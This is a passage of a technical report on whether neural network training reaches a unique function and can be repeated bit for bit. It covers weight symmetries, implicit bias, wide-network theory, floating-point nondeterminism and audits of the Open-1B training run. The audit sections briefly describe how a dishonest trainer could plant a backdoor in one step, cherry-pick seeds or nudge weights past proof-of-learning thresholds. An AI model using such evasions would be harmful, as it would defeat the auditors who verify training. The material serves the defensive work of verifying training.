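If every weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, each of the two units in that layer has a 1 in 8 chance of being permanently off in this way, so at least one will be off in 23 per cent of networks. The weights of those networks are not identifiable, although the architecture satisfies the conditions of Grillo and Montúfar's theorem. The word "most" in the paper's title refers to architectures, not to weight settings or trained networks, and Grillo and Montúfar list the size of the identifiable set as an open question.

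Removing idle units doesn't always remove the redundancy. Suppose two units in the last hidden layer have only positive incoming weights and biases. They are always on, so they simply pass on their weighted sums, p and q. If their outgoing weights to some output are α and β, then

αp + βq = α(p + 0.1q) + (β − 0.1α)q

One can therefore replace p by p + 0.1q and adjust q's outgoing weights without changing the function. Braun and colleagues described the same freedom in linear networks, but here it applies to only two units of a non-linear network. Beyond rescaling, it adds two directions in which the weights can change without affecting the function.

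Grillo and Montúfar prove that an open set of networks has this redundancy even though no smaller version of the architecture can compute the same function. The result requires at least two hidden layers, at least four units in the last one and at least two outputs. The redundant networks compute a set of functions whose dimension is two below the architecture's maximum. Removing a unit lowers that maximum by at least three, so the smaller architectures cannot compute all of these functions. A developer who has pruned every removable unit still can't assume that the remaining weights are unique.

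### Averaging two trained networks

These theorems all compare networks that compute exactly the same function, but two separate training runs rarely produce such networks. For a more forgiving test, researchers average the weights of two trained networks and check whether the resulting network still works. If the loss stays low all along the straight line between the two sets of weights, the networks have linear mode connectivity.

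Averaging two networks' weights usually requires matching their units first. A common method is to run both networks on the same inputs, measure the correlation between each unit in one and each unit in the other, choose the pairing with the highest total correlation, and reorder the second network's units to match. For the two orderings of the |x| network, plain averaging gives a network that always outputs zero, while averaging after matching gives |x| back.

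Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, tested pairs of networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The loss between two standard networks rose steeply, but matching their units first made the rise fairly small. This suggests that the order of the units accounts for much of the distance between separately trained networks.

They also asked whether an architecture could make matching unnecessary. In some networks, they fixed a random selection of each unit's weights before training, with a different selection for each unit and the same fixed weights in every run, so that no two units were formally interchangeable. When the fixed weights were all zero, averaging unmatched networks still worked badly. When the fixed weights had large random values, averaging without matching worked well for simple networks trained on MNIST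 and to some degree for the larger networks trained on CIFAR-10.

The explanation is that, in real images, a unit with no access to one pixel can often recover its value from neighbouring pixels, so it can still compute the same feature as another unit. Bürgin and colleagues measure how large a unit's trainable weights must be to compute a given feature on the inputs it actually receives. If two units need trainable weights of about the same size, either may learn the feature, depending on the seed. When the fixed weights are large, some features require much larger trainable weights in one unit than in another.

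Even these work poorly on very simple data. In a synthetic experiment with 64 hidden units and large fixed weights, Bürgin and colleagues varied the number of independent directions in the data and compared the average of two unmatched networks with the originals. The average's training accuracy was lower by 46.4 percentage points with two directions, 15.7 with eight and 6.1 with 32, though they tested only two pairs of networks for each number of directions. With few directions, the fixed parts of the 64 units lie close together, so many units become nearly interchangeable again.

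Bürgin and colleagues use "neuron identifiability" to mean that the same units learn the same features across runs with a given architecture and dataset. Grillo and Montúfar's identifiability instead concerns whether a network's function determines its weights. When the fixed weights used to enforce neuron identifiability dominate, training can't move a network far from its random starting features, and Bürgin and colleagues prove that such a network cannot approximate certain targets well.

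An assessor can't tell from an averaging test alone whether two networks compute the same function. Two networks with low loss along the line between them may still make different predictions, since they could have similar accuracy and err on different inputs. The average can also fail when the functions are identical, as with Ramakrishnan's two networks. However their units are paired, the average outputs −7.5 or −8 at the origin instead of −6.

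### Starting from data instead of the function

The identifiability theorems take the function as known at every possible input, while training sees only a finite number of examples. Suppose the examples are x = 1, 2 and 3, with targets 1, 2 and 3. The network

ReLU(x) + v·ReLU(−x)

fits them perfectly for any value of v, because its second unit is off at all three points. At x = −1 its output is v, which could be anything. No theorem about recovering weights from a function can choose among these functions, and which one training reaches depends on the training method.

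Comparing the functional dimension with the number of examples gives a rough check of whether the examples determine the function. The network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has a functional dimension of ten, so if it fits nine examples exactly, infinitely many other functions of the same architecture usually fit them too. Having more than ten examples removes this reason for ambiguity, but more than one function may still fit.

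Restricted inputs cause a similar problem even with plenty of examples. If pixel values always lie between 0 and 1, a first-layer unit with negative weights and a negative bias never switches on. Its crease lies where some pixel values are negative, which the theorems allow but real images never contain, so no set of images can determine its weights. Grillo and Montúfar leave open when a finite set of inputs and outputs is enough to identify a network.

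## Checking whether neural network training reaches one function

When many functions fit the training data equally well, the training method determines which one a developer gets. An assessor has to separate the claim that training reaches a low error from the claim that every run with a low error has learned the same function. Theorists have proved the first claim for several kinds of network, and readers can easily mistake such a proof for a proof of the second.

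### A network with two weights

The smallest useful example is f(x) = abx, a network with one input, one linear hidden unit and one output. Suppose the data follow y = x, so any weights with ab = 1 fit perfectly, and the objective is half of (ab − 1)². Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, changes the weights at the rates

da/dt = (1 − ab)b and db/dt = (1 − ab)a

Therefore, a² and b² both change at the rate 2(1 − ab)ab, so a² − b² keeps its starting value throughout training. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) prove this and a version for larger linear networks in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*

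A run that starts at (0.5, 0.5) has a difference of 0 and ends at (1, 1). A run that starts at (2, 0.1) has a difference of 3.99 and ends near (2.06, 0.49). The final weights differ, but both networks compute f(x) = x.

Even here, training isn't guaranteed to reach low error. From (0.5, −0.5), both weights shrink towards 0, where the gradient vanishes and the network outputs zero for every input. Training reaches ab = 1 from any start off the line a = −b, so random starting weights almost never lead to the zero solution.

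### Fits that depend on the start

The starting weights affect only the final weights in the two-weight network, but they also affect the learned function in the bank's problem, where the columns for home ownership and insurance are identical. In the bank's problem, every correction adds the same amount to both weights, so w₁ − w₂ never changes. The earlier runs from (0, 0) and (5, 1) therefore ended at different solutions, which give a homeowner without insurance scores of 1 and 3, respectively.

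When a linear regression has more than one perfect fit, gradient descent starting from zero weights finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Each update is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the weights never move in a direction that those inputs don't cover. The objective has no term that favors small weights, so the preference for them comes from the training method alone. Researchers call this kind of preference implicit bias.

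The implicit bias changes if the same linear function is built differently. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied diagonal linear networks, which in the simplest case replace each weight wᵢ with uᵢ² − vᵢ² and train u and v instead. Suppose there is one training example, with inputs 1 and 2 and a target of 2. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 2 fit it. If every u and v starts at the same value α, gradient flow multiplies each u by some factor and divides the matching v by the same factor. The result is

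wᵢ = 2α² sinh(s·xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the input and s is a number that changes during training until the example fits. Solving for s gives a different function for each α:

| Starting value α | Learned weights (w₁, w₂) | Output for the new input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| very large | (0.400, 0.800) | 0.400 |
| 1 | (0.394, 0.803) | 0.394 |
| 0.1 | (0.097, 0.952) | 0.097 |
| 0.01 | (0.010, 0.995) | 0.010 |
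| close to zero | (0, 1) | 0 |

All five fits are perfect. Large starting weights lead to the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which ridge regression penalises, and tiny ones lead to the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, which the lasso penalises. Changing only the scale of the starting weights therefore in effect changes the penalty.

Network width and the balance between layers have similar effects. According to *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020), making such a network k times wider is equivalent to multiplying the starting scale by √k. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) shows that starting with very unequal layers pushes training towards the large-scale solution, even if the overall scale is small.

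In logistic regression on separable data, by contrast, the starting weights do not affect the limiting classifications. Soudry and colleagues proved that the direction of the weights approaches the widest-margin rule, and *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) points out that this holds for any starting weights and any small enough step size. But training always stops before the limit, and the approach is so slow that the starting weights can still affect how a borderline applicant is classified. The same applies to diagonal networks used for classification, where endless training leads to the small-scale solution even from very large starting weights.

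### Very wide networks

The best-known positive results concern networks with enormous numbers of hidden units. To follow them, it helps to look at how one small step of gradient descent changes a network's output. For squared error and a step size η, the output at an input x changes by about

−η Σⱼ Θ(x, xⱼ)(f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)

where the sum runs over the training examples. The kernel Θ(x, xⱼ) multiplies each weight's effect on the output at x by its effect on the output at xⱼ, and adds up the products. If Θ is large, correcting the error at xⱼ also moves the output at x a long way.

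In an ordinary network, Θ depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that as the width goes to infinity, Θ approaches a fixed formula that depends on the architecture, and it stays constant during training. The problem is then convex in the function, even though it is not convex in the weights. If the matrix K of kernel values between training inputs is positive definite, which requires all training inputs to be different, the training error goes to zero.

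At about the same time, Simon Du and colleagues proved that gradient descent also brings the training error of a finite two-layer network to zero if the network is wide enough.

Neither result makes the learned function independent of the seed. When training ends, the output at a new input x is

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X)K⁻¹(y − f₀(X))

where f₀ is the function that the random starting weights compute, X stands for the training inputs and y for their targets. Suppose there is one training example with a target of 1, and the kernel between it and x is half its kernel with itself. If one seed starts with outputs of 0.3 at x and −0.2 at the training input, it finishes with 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.9 at x. Another seed that starts with −0.1 and 0.4 finishes with 0.2. Both networks fit the training example exactly.

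*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) shows that, across seeds, the outputs of these final functions at any set of inputs follow a normal distribution whose mean and covariance have exact formulas. The developer can remove this variation by subtracting f₀ from the network's output before training. Every seed then begins with the zero function and, in the limit, ends with the same trained function.

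The theorem has demanding conditions. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) notes that Jacot and colleagues let the width of every hidden layer go to infinity and limited the training time. The more serious difficulty is that such networks don't learn the way practical ones do. With m hidden units, each weight typically moves by only about 1/√m, and the output changes because these many small movements add up. Simon and colleagues explain that the hidden representations hardly change either, so the network never develops new features. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) compares such a network to a fixed feature extractor and adds that, in fully connected networks of this kind, depth alone doesn't seem to improve performance on new data.

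Networks in practical use learn features, which means their kernels change during training. An assessor can check this by computing Θ for a few hundred pairs of inputs before and after training. If the values have changed substantially, the formula above doesn't describe the trained network.

### Wide networks that learn features

Whether a wide network learns features depends on how its outputs and starting weights shrink as the width grows. In the kernel results, the output is the sum of the hidden units' contributions divided by √m, where m is the number of hidden units. Dividing by m instead makes the output an average over units, so each unit has to move a substantial distance to change the output. Theorists call the infinite-width version of this set-up the mean-field limit.

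In this limit, the network is described by the distribution of its units' weights. Reordering the units does not change this distribution, which removes that symmetry. The output is also linear in the distribution, which makes squared error convex again. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) reports that training becomes deterministic despite the random start, so all seeds produce the same function and there is no need to subtract f₀.

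This would be close to what an assessor wants if real networks were infinitely wide and training always converged. Recent work addresses both conditions. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit and Poon, 2026) covers a broad class of models with one trained layer of units, including attention layers with many heads. Petit and Poon prove that if training converges in the infinite-width limit, it converges to a global minimum. The theorem does not establish that training converges, and a problem can have several global minima.

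Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, compare a finite network with its infinite-width counterpart. The usual bound on the gap between the two grows exponentially with training time, so it soon becomes useless. Glasgow and Bruna's bound holds at all times, as long as the infinite network's loss falls towards its minimum faster than about 1/t². If the loss falls like 1/t³, for example, the squared gap between the two functions shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m, where m is the number of hidden units, so a hundred times as many units cuts the bound to a tenth. Since two runs with different seeds both stay close to the same infinite network, they stay close to each other. But the theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer, and Glasgow and Bruna checked whether the loss falls fast enough only in synthetic examples.

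The result closest to Lipton's sense requires a change to training. In *Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, Nitanda, Lee and colleagues (2025) analyse two-layer networks trained with a squared penalty and with random noise added to the weights at every step. In the infinite-width limit, the noise acts like an extra term that favours spread-out distributions and makes the objective strictly convex. If the units are bounded and smooth and a best distribution exists, that distribution is unique and training approaches it from any reasonable start. With N units, the remaining gap in the objective is proportional to 1/N.

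The speed of convergence depends on a constant that Nitanda and colleagues estimate as

α = (2λ′/λ) exp(−R²/(2λλ′) − 4R/√(2λλ′))

where λ is the strength of the noise, λ′ is the strength of the penalty, and R limits how strongly any example can pull on a unit. With R = 1 and both strengths equal to 1, α is about 0.07. With both equal to 0.1, it is about 2 × 10⁻³⁴, and the guaranteed convergence time is far too long for any computer. Heavy noise and a heavy penalty make the guarantee usable, but they also make it harder to fit the data. Training may well be faster in practice than the bound suggests, but then the developer is relying on observation and no longer on the theorem.

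### Rewriting a small network as a convex problem

Pilanci and Ergen studied two-layer ReLU networks of finite width in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (2020). For each training example, a ReLU unit is either on or off. A finite dataset allows finitely many on-off patterns, and a unit with a known pattern is linear on the training data. One can therefore list all the patterns in advance and choose a single vector of weights for each, instead of training units whose patterns may change.

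A ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights can be rescaled without changing its output. Under a squared penalty on the weights, often called weight decay, the smallest penalty achievable this way is proportional to the length of the unit's incoming weight vector times the size of its outgoing weight. The new problem is convex and penalises the sum of the chosen vectors' lengths, much as the lasso penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. It also requires each vector to produce the pattern assigned to it. According to *Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022), this problem has the same minimum value as the original if the network has enough hidden units, and one more than the number of training examples is always enough.

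The number of patterns limits the method to small problems. With 100 examples and ten independent features, there are typically about four trillion.

A convex problem, such as the lasso, can have many solutions. Mishkin and Pilanci (2023) worked out the complete set of solutions in *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks*. All the optimal networks give the same outputs on the training examples. If the convex problem has only one solution, the optimal network is also unique, apart from reordering and splitting units. To test this, an assessor can list the outputs on the training examples of every unit that appears in some optimal network. The convex solution is unique exactly when none of these lists is a weighted sum of the others.

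Mishkin and Pilanci also found that networks that are equally optimal under the training objective can differ widely on new data. For each of ten small classification datasets, they trained a network and then searched the set of optima for networks with the same training error and total squared weights but different test accuracy. The gap between the best and worst networks they found was at least 10 percentage points on eight datasets and at least 20 on four. On a dataset about colic in horses, accuracy ranged from 59 to 85 per cent. Separate training runs would probably differ less, because they deliberately looked for extremes and used the test labels to find some of them.

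Mishkin and Pilanci show that adding a small squared penalty to the convex version, on top of the existing penalty, makes it strongly convex. It then has exactly one solution on every dataset, and so gives one learned function, just as a squared penalty made the bank's weights unique. If there are too many patterns to list, the developer can use a random sample of them, but the answer then depends on the sample.

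### Testing whether the start still matters

Das and colleagues tested how much the scale of the starting weights affects practical networks. They trained ResNet-9, a small image network, to sort the photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes. Their main experiment trained 6,250 networks, one for each combination of 25 starting scales (from 0.1 to 2.5 times a standard value), five optimisers (rules for turning gradients into weight changes), five batch sizes and ten seeds.

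With plain gradient descent on batches of 128 images and a small step size, mean test accuracy fell from 85.0 per cent at the smallest scale to 58.6 per cent at the largest. The networks classified more than 99.5 per cent of the training images correctly at every scale, so a developer who checked only training accuracy would have missed the difference.

The table shows how much mean test accuracy varied between starting scales under other methods, all with batches of 128. Adam adjusts the step size separately for each weight. The standard recipe combines a large step size with momentum (which carries over part of the previous step), a squared penalty and randomly altered copies of the images.

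| Training method | Spread between starting scales (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent, step size 0.001 | 26.5 |
| Step size 0.01 | 23.8 |
| Step size 0.01, penalty 0.001 | 17.4 |
| Step size 0.01, penalty 0.005 | 0.9 |
| Adam, step size 0.001 | 4.3 |
| Standard recipe | 0.0 |

The second, third and fourth rows each come from a single seed, and the last row compares only the smallest and largest scales. Training longer made little difference to the spread. With batches of 16, it was 22.8 points after 300 passes through the data and 21.9 after 5,000, although the longer experiment also used one seed.

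The two-weight network helps explain the pattern. Gradient flow preserves a² − b² exactly, and gradient descent with ordinary step sizes nearly preserves it. With a step size of 0.1, a run from (2, 0.1) reduces the difference only from 3.99 to 3.95. By contrast, a squared penalty of strength λ multiplies the difference by e^(−2λt) after time t, where t is the sum of the step sizes.

If we ignore the gradual reduction of the step size during training, λt is about 0.94 for the third row of the table and 4.7 for the fourth. In the two-weight network, 15 per cent of the starting difference would remain at the first value and less than 0.01 per cent at the second. Das and colleagues offer this as a guide to their results, not as a theorem about ResNets.

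Deeper networks sometimes failed to reach a low training error. With plain gradient descent and the largest starting weights, the 56-layer ResNet classified only 60.7 per cent of its training images correctly.

The result for the standard recipe is encouraging, but it concerns average accuracy. Networks from both extremes scored 94.2 per cent, and two networks with that accuracy could disagree on up to 11.6 per cent of the test images if they made their errors on different images. Das and colleagues also averaged over seeds, so their measure can't detect differences between individual runs at the same scale.

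Experiments on individual runs suggest that the start still matters. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a network partway through training, altered one slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order, keeping every other random choice fixed. Early in training, changing a single weight led the copies to different solutions, and averaging their weights gave a network with a much higher loss. The same change made later in training had no such effect.

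The copies were less likely to separate when networks were wider or shallower, or when the step size increased more gradually at the start of training, but these changes didn't prevent separation near the beginning. Pre-trained networks were far more stable, although more pre-training sometimes made language models less stable. A high loss between two sets of weights doesn't prove that their functions differ, as Ramakrishnan's pair of identical functions showed. Establishing a difference requires comparing their predictions.

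### How much of Lipton's statement still stands

Lipton's 2016 statement that modern deep learning methods "lack this sort of algorithmic transparency" is now too strong as a claim about all neural networks. For some very wide networks, theorists can prove that training reaches zero error and identify the function it reaches. A version of two-layer ReLU networks meets Lipton's standard in full if the developer solves the convex problem with the extra squared penalty and the dataset is small enough for the developer to list every pattern.

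Lipton's statement still holds for the networks that companies deploy. None of these theorems guarantees that standard training will fit every dataset with a deep network of ordinary width, let alone that it will always find the same function. The best guarantees come from changing the training method, but the changes either require too much computation or are too restrictive for a large model.

A supplier who cites a convergence theorem should be able to state whether it concerns the training error or the learned function, and should show that the width, starting weights, step size and penalty used in the real training run satisfy the theorem's conditions. No supplier can currently show this for a large language model.

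## Making a training run repeat bit for bit

No theorem establishes which function standard training reaches, so developers have to train several networks and compare them. But they can attribute a difference to the seed only if the same seed gives the same network twice, and it often doesn't. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) fixed the software version, the seed and the library's deterministic settings, but training still produced different results on three types of GPU. They note that networks trained on different GPUs can have similar accuracy but make very different predictions.

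### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 1230, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, it rounds 1234 to 1230 after each addition, so the sum is 1230. If it adds the two fours first, it gets the exact answer, 1238, and rounds it to 1240. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, which means the grouping of the numbers can change the sum.

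Real formats keep more digits but have the same problem. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), eight numbers that should cancel to zero gave 102 different sums, depending on the order in which they were added. Later rounding can enlarge a difference. Srivastava and colleagues added 10.02, 13.1628… and 0.2 in two orders and got 32-bit results that differed only in the last digits. But the results lay on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so in a 16-bit format one became 23.390625 and the other 23.375.

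A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of small processors, and different GPUs split it differently, so their results can round differently. Training can then amplify these small differences, as it amplified the change to a single weight in the experiments by Kwok and colleagues.

### Other differences between machines

In *Open-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a language model whose training anyone can repeat exactly, one step at a time. To make this possible, they had to remove many sources of variation besides the order of addition within a chip.

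| Source | What differs | Rule in Open-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Order of addition | chips split long sums in different ways | one order on every chip |
| Fused multiply-add | some chips compute a × b + c with one rounding, others with two | always round twice |
| Very small numbers | Apple GPUs turn numbers extremely close to zero into zero; other chips keep them by default | always turn them into zero |
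| Random numbers | the same seed gives different sequences on different chips | compute the i-th number directly from the seed and i |
| Averages | ordinary processors divide, while NVIDIA GPUs multiply by a reciprocal | always multiply |
| Data order | changing the number of GPUs reorders the data | define one sequence before sharing it out |
| Communication | network software chooses the order in which GPUs combine their results | one order for any network |

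To compute 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60, the three-digit machine gets 0.01 if it rounds the product to 5.61 before subtracting, but 0.0088 if it fuses the two operations and keeps the full product.

Most machine-learning libraries have a deterministic mode, but it doesn't make a run bitwise reproducible. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the guarantee for this mode in PyTorch, a widely used library, covers only one release on one platform.

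Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, tested seven matrix multiplications on three NVIDIA GPU models. None of the seven gave the same bits on all three GPUs with NVIDIA's standard library, but all seven did when the order of addition was fixed. One reason for such differences is autotuning, in which software times several versions of an operation and keeps the fastest. Autotuning picked the same version on all three GPUs for only three of nine operations, and repeating the search on one GPU changed one of the versions picked.

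### Why identical questions get different answers

The order of addition also affects trained models in use. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to the language model Qwen3-235B. The software always picked the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so the answers should have been identical, but 80 distinct answers came back. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

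In some training operations, a GPU's processors finish in an unpredictable order and the GPU adds their results as they arrive. This is a common explanation for why results vary between runs, but generating text normally involves no such operations. The company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time.

The actual cause was the number of other requests. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and its software splits sums differently for different batch sizes. The server is deterministic if it receives the same set of requests, but no user controls what everyone else sends. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the effect on NVIDIA and Huawei chips and found that it mainly alters token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and hardly changes those near 1.

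An operation is batch-invariant if the result for one request doesn't depend on how many other requests share its batch. Thinking Machines Lab made the operations that involve long sums batch-invariant, after which all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 answers rose from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with an improved version of one operation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, a follow-up by the developers of another server program, reports an average slowdown of 34 per cent.

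Anyone repeating this test should confirm that the input is constant. Cooper and colleagues found that one model's template inserts the current date into every prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, the GPUs appeared to produce different outputs for up to 37.6 per cent of prompts, although with a fixed date their outputs would have matched on every prompt.

Batch invariance also matters for training. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and training adjusts its weights according to how well those answers score, so a changed answer changes the weights. LMSYS obtained two identical runs of this kind with an 8-billion-parameter model. This required a fixed seed, batch-invariant generation, a different version of the attention software, deterministic modes in two training libraries and a fixed method for combining results between GPUs.

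### Open-1B and its audit

The company Gensyn trained Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens. The run took 29.5 days and 80,957 steps on 48 GPUs in six machines. Every random choice came from a single seed, 42. Gensyn published the training data, the code, a copy of the weights from every hundredth step, and a program for auditing the run.

Gensyn has a commercial interest in this kind of audit. Its page *Verde*, about an earlier verification system, describes the company's plan for a global market in computing power, where buyers need to check the work of suppliers they don't trust.

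Open-1B's data loader defines a single sequence of passages and assigns them to the GPUs in turn, whereas ordinary loaders shuffle the data separately for each GPU. With 48 GPUs, numbered from 0, passage 50 goes to GPU 2, but with 32 it would go to GPU 18. Each training step contains the same passages either way, so Gensyn could change the size of the cluster, and an auditor can use a single computer.

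The gradients from all 48 GPUs also have to be added in a known order. Within a machine, the software adds them in order of GPU number. It then combines the totals from the six machines as

((0 + 1) + (2 + 3)) + (4 + 5)

To audit a step, one computer does the work of all 48 GPUs in turn, adds the gradients in exactly this order, and compares the hash of its result with the one published for that step. A hash is a short code that almost certainly changes if a single bit of its input changes. Open-1B's hashes cover the data, weights, gradients and optimiser state. The audit program runs on NVIDIA GPUs, ordinary processors and Apple computers.

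At the speed Donaghy and colleagues report for one machine, a single GPU of the type they used would take about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and about 2.4 years to replay the whole run. They therefore propose that many people each audit a few steps. Auditors can check each step exactly, but confidence in the whole run depends on how many steps they check. If they replay a random 1 per cent, a trainer who tampered with 300 steps has about a 5 per cent chance of escaping detection, and one who tampered with a single step has a 99 per cent chance. Tampering with a single step may be enough to do harm, because a few examples can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

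If every step passes, the declared data, code and seed produced the published weights. This is much stronger evidence than a developer's word, and it rules out secret additions to the training data. It doesn't make the published data safe, since the replay would reproduce any backdoor hidden in the public documents. A mistake in Gensyn's proprietary arithmetic library would appear in both the original run and the replay.

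The audit provides no evidence about other seeds. Seed 43 might have led to a different function, and the replay of seed 42 would still match to the last bit. A developer could train with 20 seeds, publish the model with the best results and pass the audit, because the hashes cover only the published run.

A successful replay also does not explain what the network learned. In reinforcement learning, *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) notes that exact replay can confirm that a record is intact without confirming that rules extracted from the network explain it faithfully.

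### What exact repetition costs

Donaghy and colleagues estimate that a reproducible run takes about five times as long as one in optimised PyTorch. Their measurements show what this slowdown includes, with the speed of ordinary PyTorch divided by the speed in each row given in brackets.

| Training software | Tokens per second, one machine | Tokens per second, six machines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch, 16-bit | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
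| Reproducible, 16-bit (bf16) | 23,600 (12.2) | 129,100 (8.8) |
| Reproducible, 8-bit (int8) | 42,100 (6.8) | 217,500 (5.2) |
| Reproducible, 8-bit, with a hash at every step | 40,000 (7.2) | 169,400 (6.7) |

The figure of five compares 8-bit reproducible training with 16-bit ordinary training and leaves out the hashes, which an audit needs. The gap is also smaller on six machines partly because their slow network slowed ordinary PyTorch more than it slowed reproducible training. When both used the same 16-bit format on one machine, reproducible training was 12.2 times slower.

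Using 8-bit numbers saved time but left the training loss about 0.2 higher than in an ordinary 16-bit run. The slow software also limited how much data Gensyn could use. Open-1B averages 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, a similar model trained on ten times as many tokens.

A newer method needs much less computation because it doesn't fix the order of addition. A machine that keeps four digits gets 1238 from 1230, 4 and 4 in any order, because it never rounds. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to training with 4-bit numbers. Products of such short numbers often fit exactly into the 32-bit totals that GPUs normally use. For many operations, the software checks whether a total is certain to be exact, keeps the fast result if it is, and otherwise computes an exact sum by a slower method. It goes straight to the slower method where the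 check would rarely succeed.

In training runs of an 8-billion-parameter model, Rhyner and colleagues got identical bits on AMD and NVIDIA chips, though the runs lasted only 200 steps, far fewer than Open-1B's. With large inputs, their method increased the time per step by 11.8 to 60.5 per cent but was still faster than their 16-bit baselines. That speed advantage depends on the 4-bit format. The overhead can be smaller for developers who only need a run to repeat on an unchanged setup. Rhyner and colleagues list an overhead of 2 per cent for the deterministic mode of Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training library.

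At least one developer of very large models has made deterministic training part of its normal system. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by DeepSeek, describes deterministic, batch-invariant operations for training and use. DeepSeek replaced NVIDIA's matrix multiplication library, which changes its method with the batch size. Each processor now writes its gradients to its own storage area, and a later operation adds them in a fixed order instead of the order in which they arrive.

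DeepSeek says these methods reduce performance only minimally. It adopted them to make faults easier to find and to keep training and use consistent. If the loss jumps, for instance, engineers can replay the same steps and look for the cause. *DeepSeek-V4* is good evidence that large-scale training can be deterministic, but outsiders could not audit such a run without its data, code and intermediate weights. Donaghy and colleagues class DeepSeek's models as open-weight, meaning that developers release the final weights but may keep data and methods private.

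### Checking a run when the bits don't match

Before exact replay across different chips was practical, researchers proposed checks that tolerate small differences. In *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), the trainer saves the weights at intervals and records which data it used between them. A verifier repeats the training for some of these intervals and measures the distance between the recomputed weights and the saved ones. An interval passes if the distance is below a threshold chosen to allow for hardware differences.

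This gives weaker evidence than Open-1B's audit, even for the intervals the verifier checks, because many different sets of weights lie within the threshold. If the threshold is 0.01, a dishonest trainer could push the weights by 0.009 in a chosen direction in every interval and pass every check, yet after 100 intervals the pushes could add up to 0.9. *OVIG* (2026) warns that generous thresholds invite attacks, especially when the intervals are long.

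Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record by working backwards from the final weights would take at least as much work as honest training. But *SciCheck* (2026) reports that later researchers found ways to construct passing records with less work.

Srivastava and colleagues remove the need for a threshold by having the trainer record which way it rounds each number that falls near a rounding boundary. The auditor copies those choices and gets identical weights on a different GPU. This worked across three NVIDIA GPU models for networks of 23 million and 117 million parameters. If the trainer and auditor disagree, they compare hashes from the middle of the run, then from the middle of the half where the disagreement began, and keep halving until they find the first disputed step. This would take about 17 comparisons for a run as long as Open-1B's.

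Exact replay still takes a lot of computation when a verifier has to repeat many steps. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) reduce this work by saving a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and replaying only a random selection of updates. In their reference run with a 2-billion-parameter model, this added at most 19 per cent to the training time. Their practical version assumes that the trainer can't alter the program that signs the record. The chance of catching a cheat rises with the number of false updates, as it does in partial audits of Open-1B, so a supplier who relies on such a scheme should state how many steps a verifier has replayed.

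## Measuring how much separate runs differ

Once a training run repeats exactly, a developer can train several models and find out how much of their behaviour is due to chance.

### Setting up the comparison

Summers and Dinneen (2021) set out a simple protocol in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. Each source of randomness, such as the starting weights or the data order, gets its own seed. To measure the effect of one source, the developer varies its seed over many runs and holds the others constant. Some GPU operations vary without any seed, so the developer can only switch that variation on or off. Varying all the sources together gives the total effect.

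The developer can also draw a fresh data sample for each run, but should report the effect of changing the data separately, because a bank, for example, can fix its seeds but not which applicants it gets next year.

The report should give the spread of scores across runs, usually as a standard deviation, and the average disagreement across all pairs of models. It should repeat both measurements on inputs unlike the training data, because models that behave similarly on familiar inputs can differ on these.

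Three runs are often too few. If one run in ten goes wrong, a developer has a 73 per cent chance of missing the problem with three runs and needs 29 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. *Learning to be Reproducible* (Ahmed, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier advice to use at least 25 runs.

### Equal accuracy and different predictions

Suppose two models each answer yes-or-no questions with 90 per cent accuracy. They could disagree on anywhere from none of the questions, if they get the same ones wrong, to 20 per cent, if they never get the same one wrong. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 18 per cent (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), since they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong.

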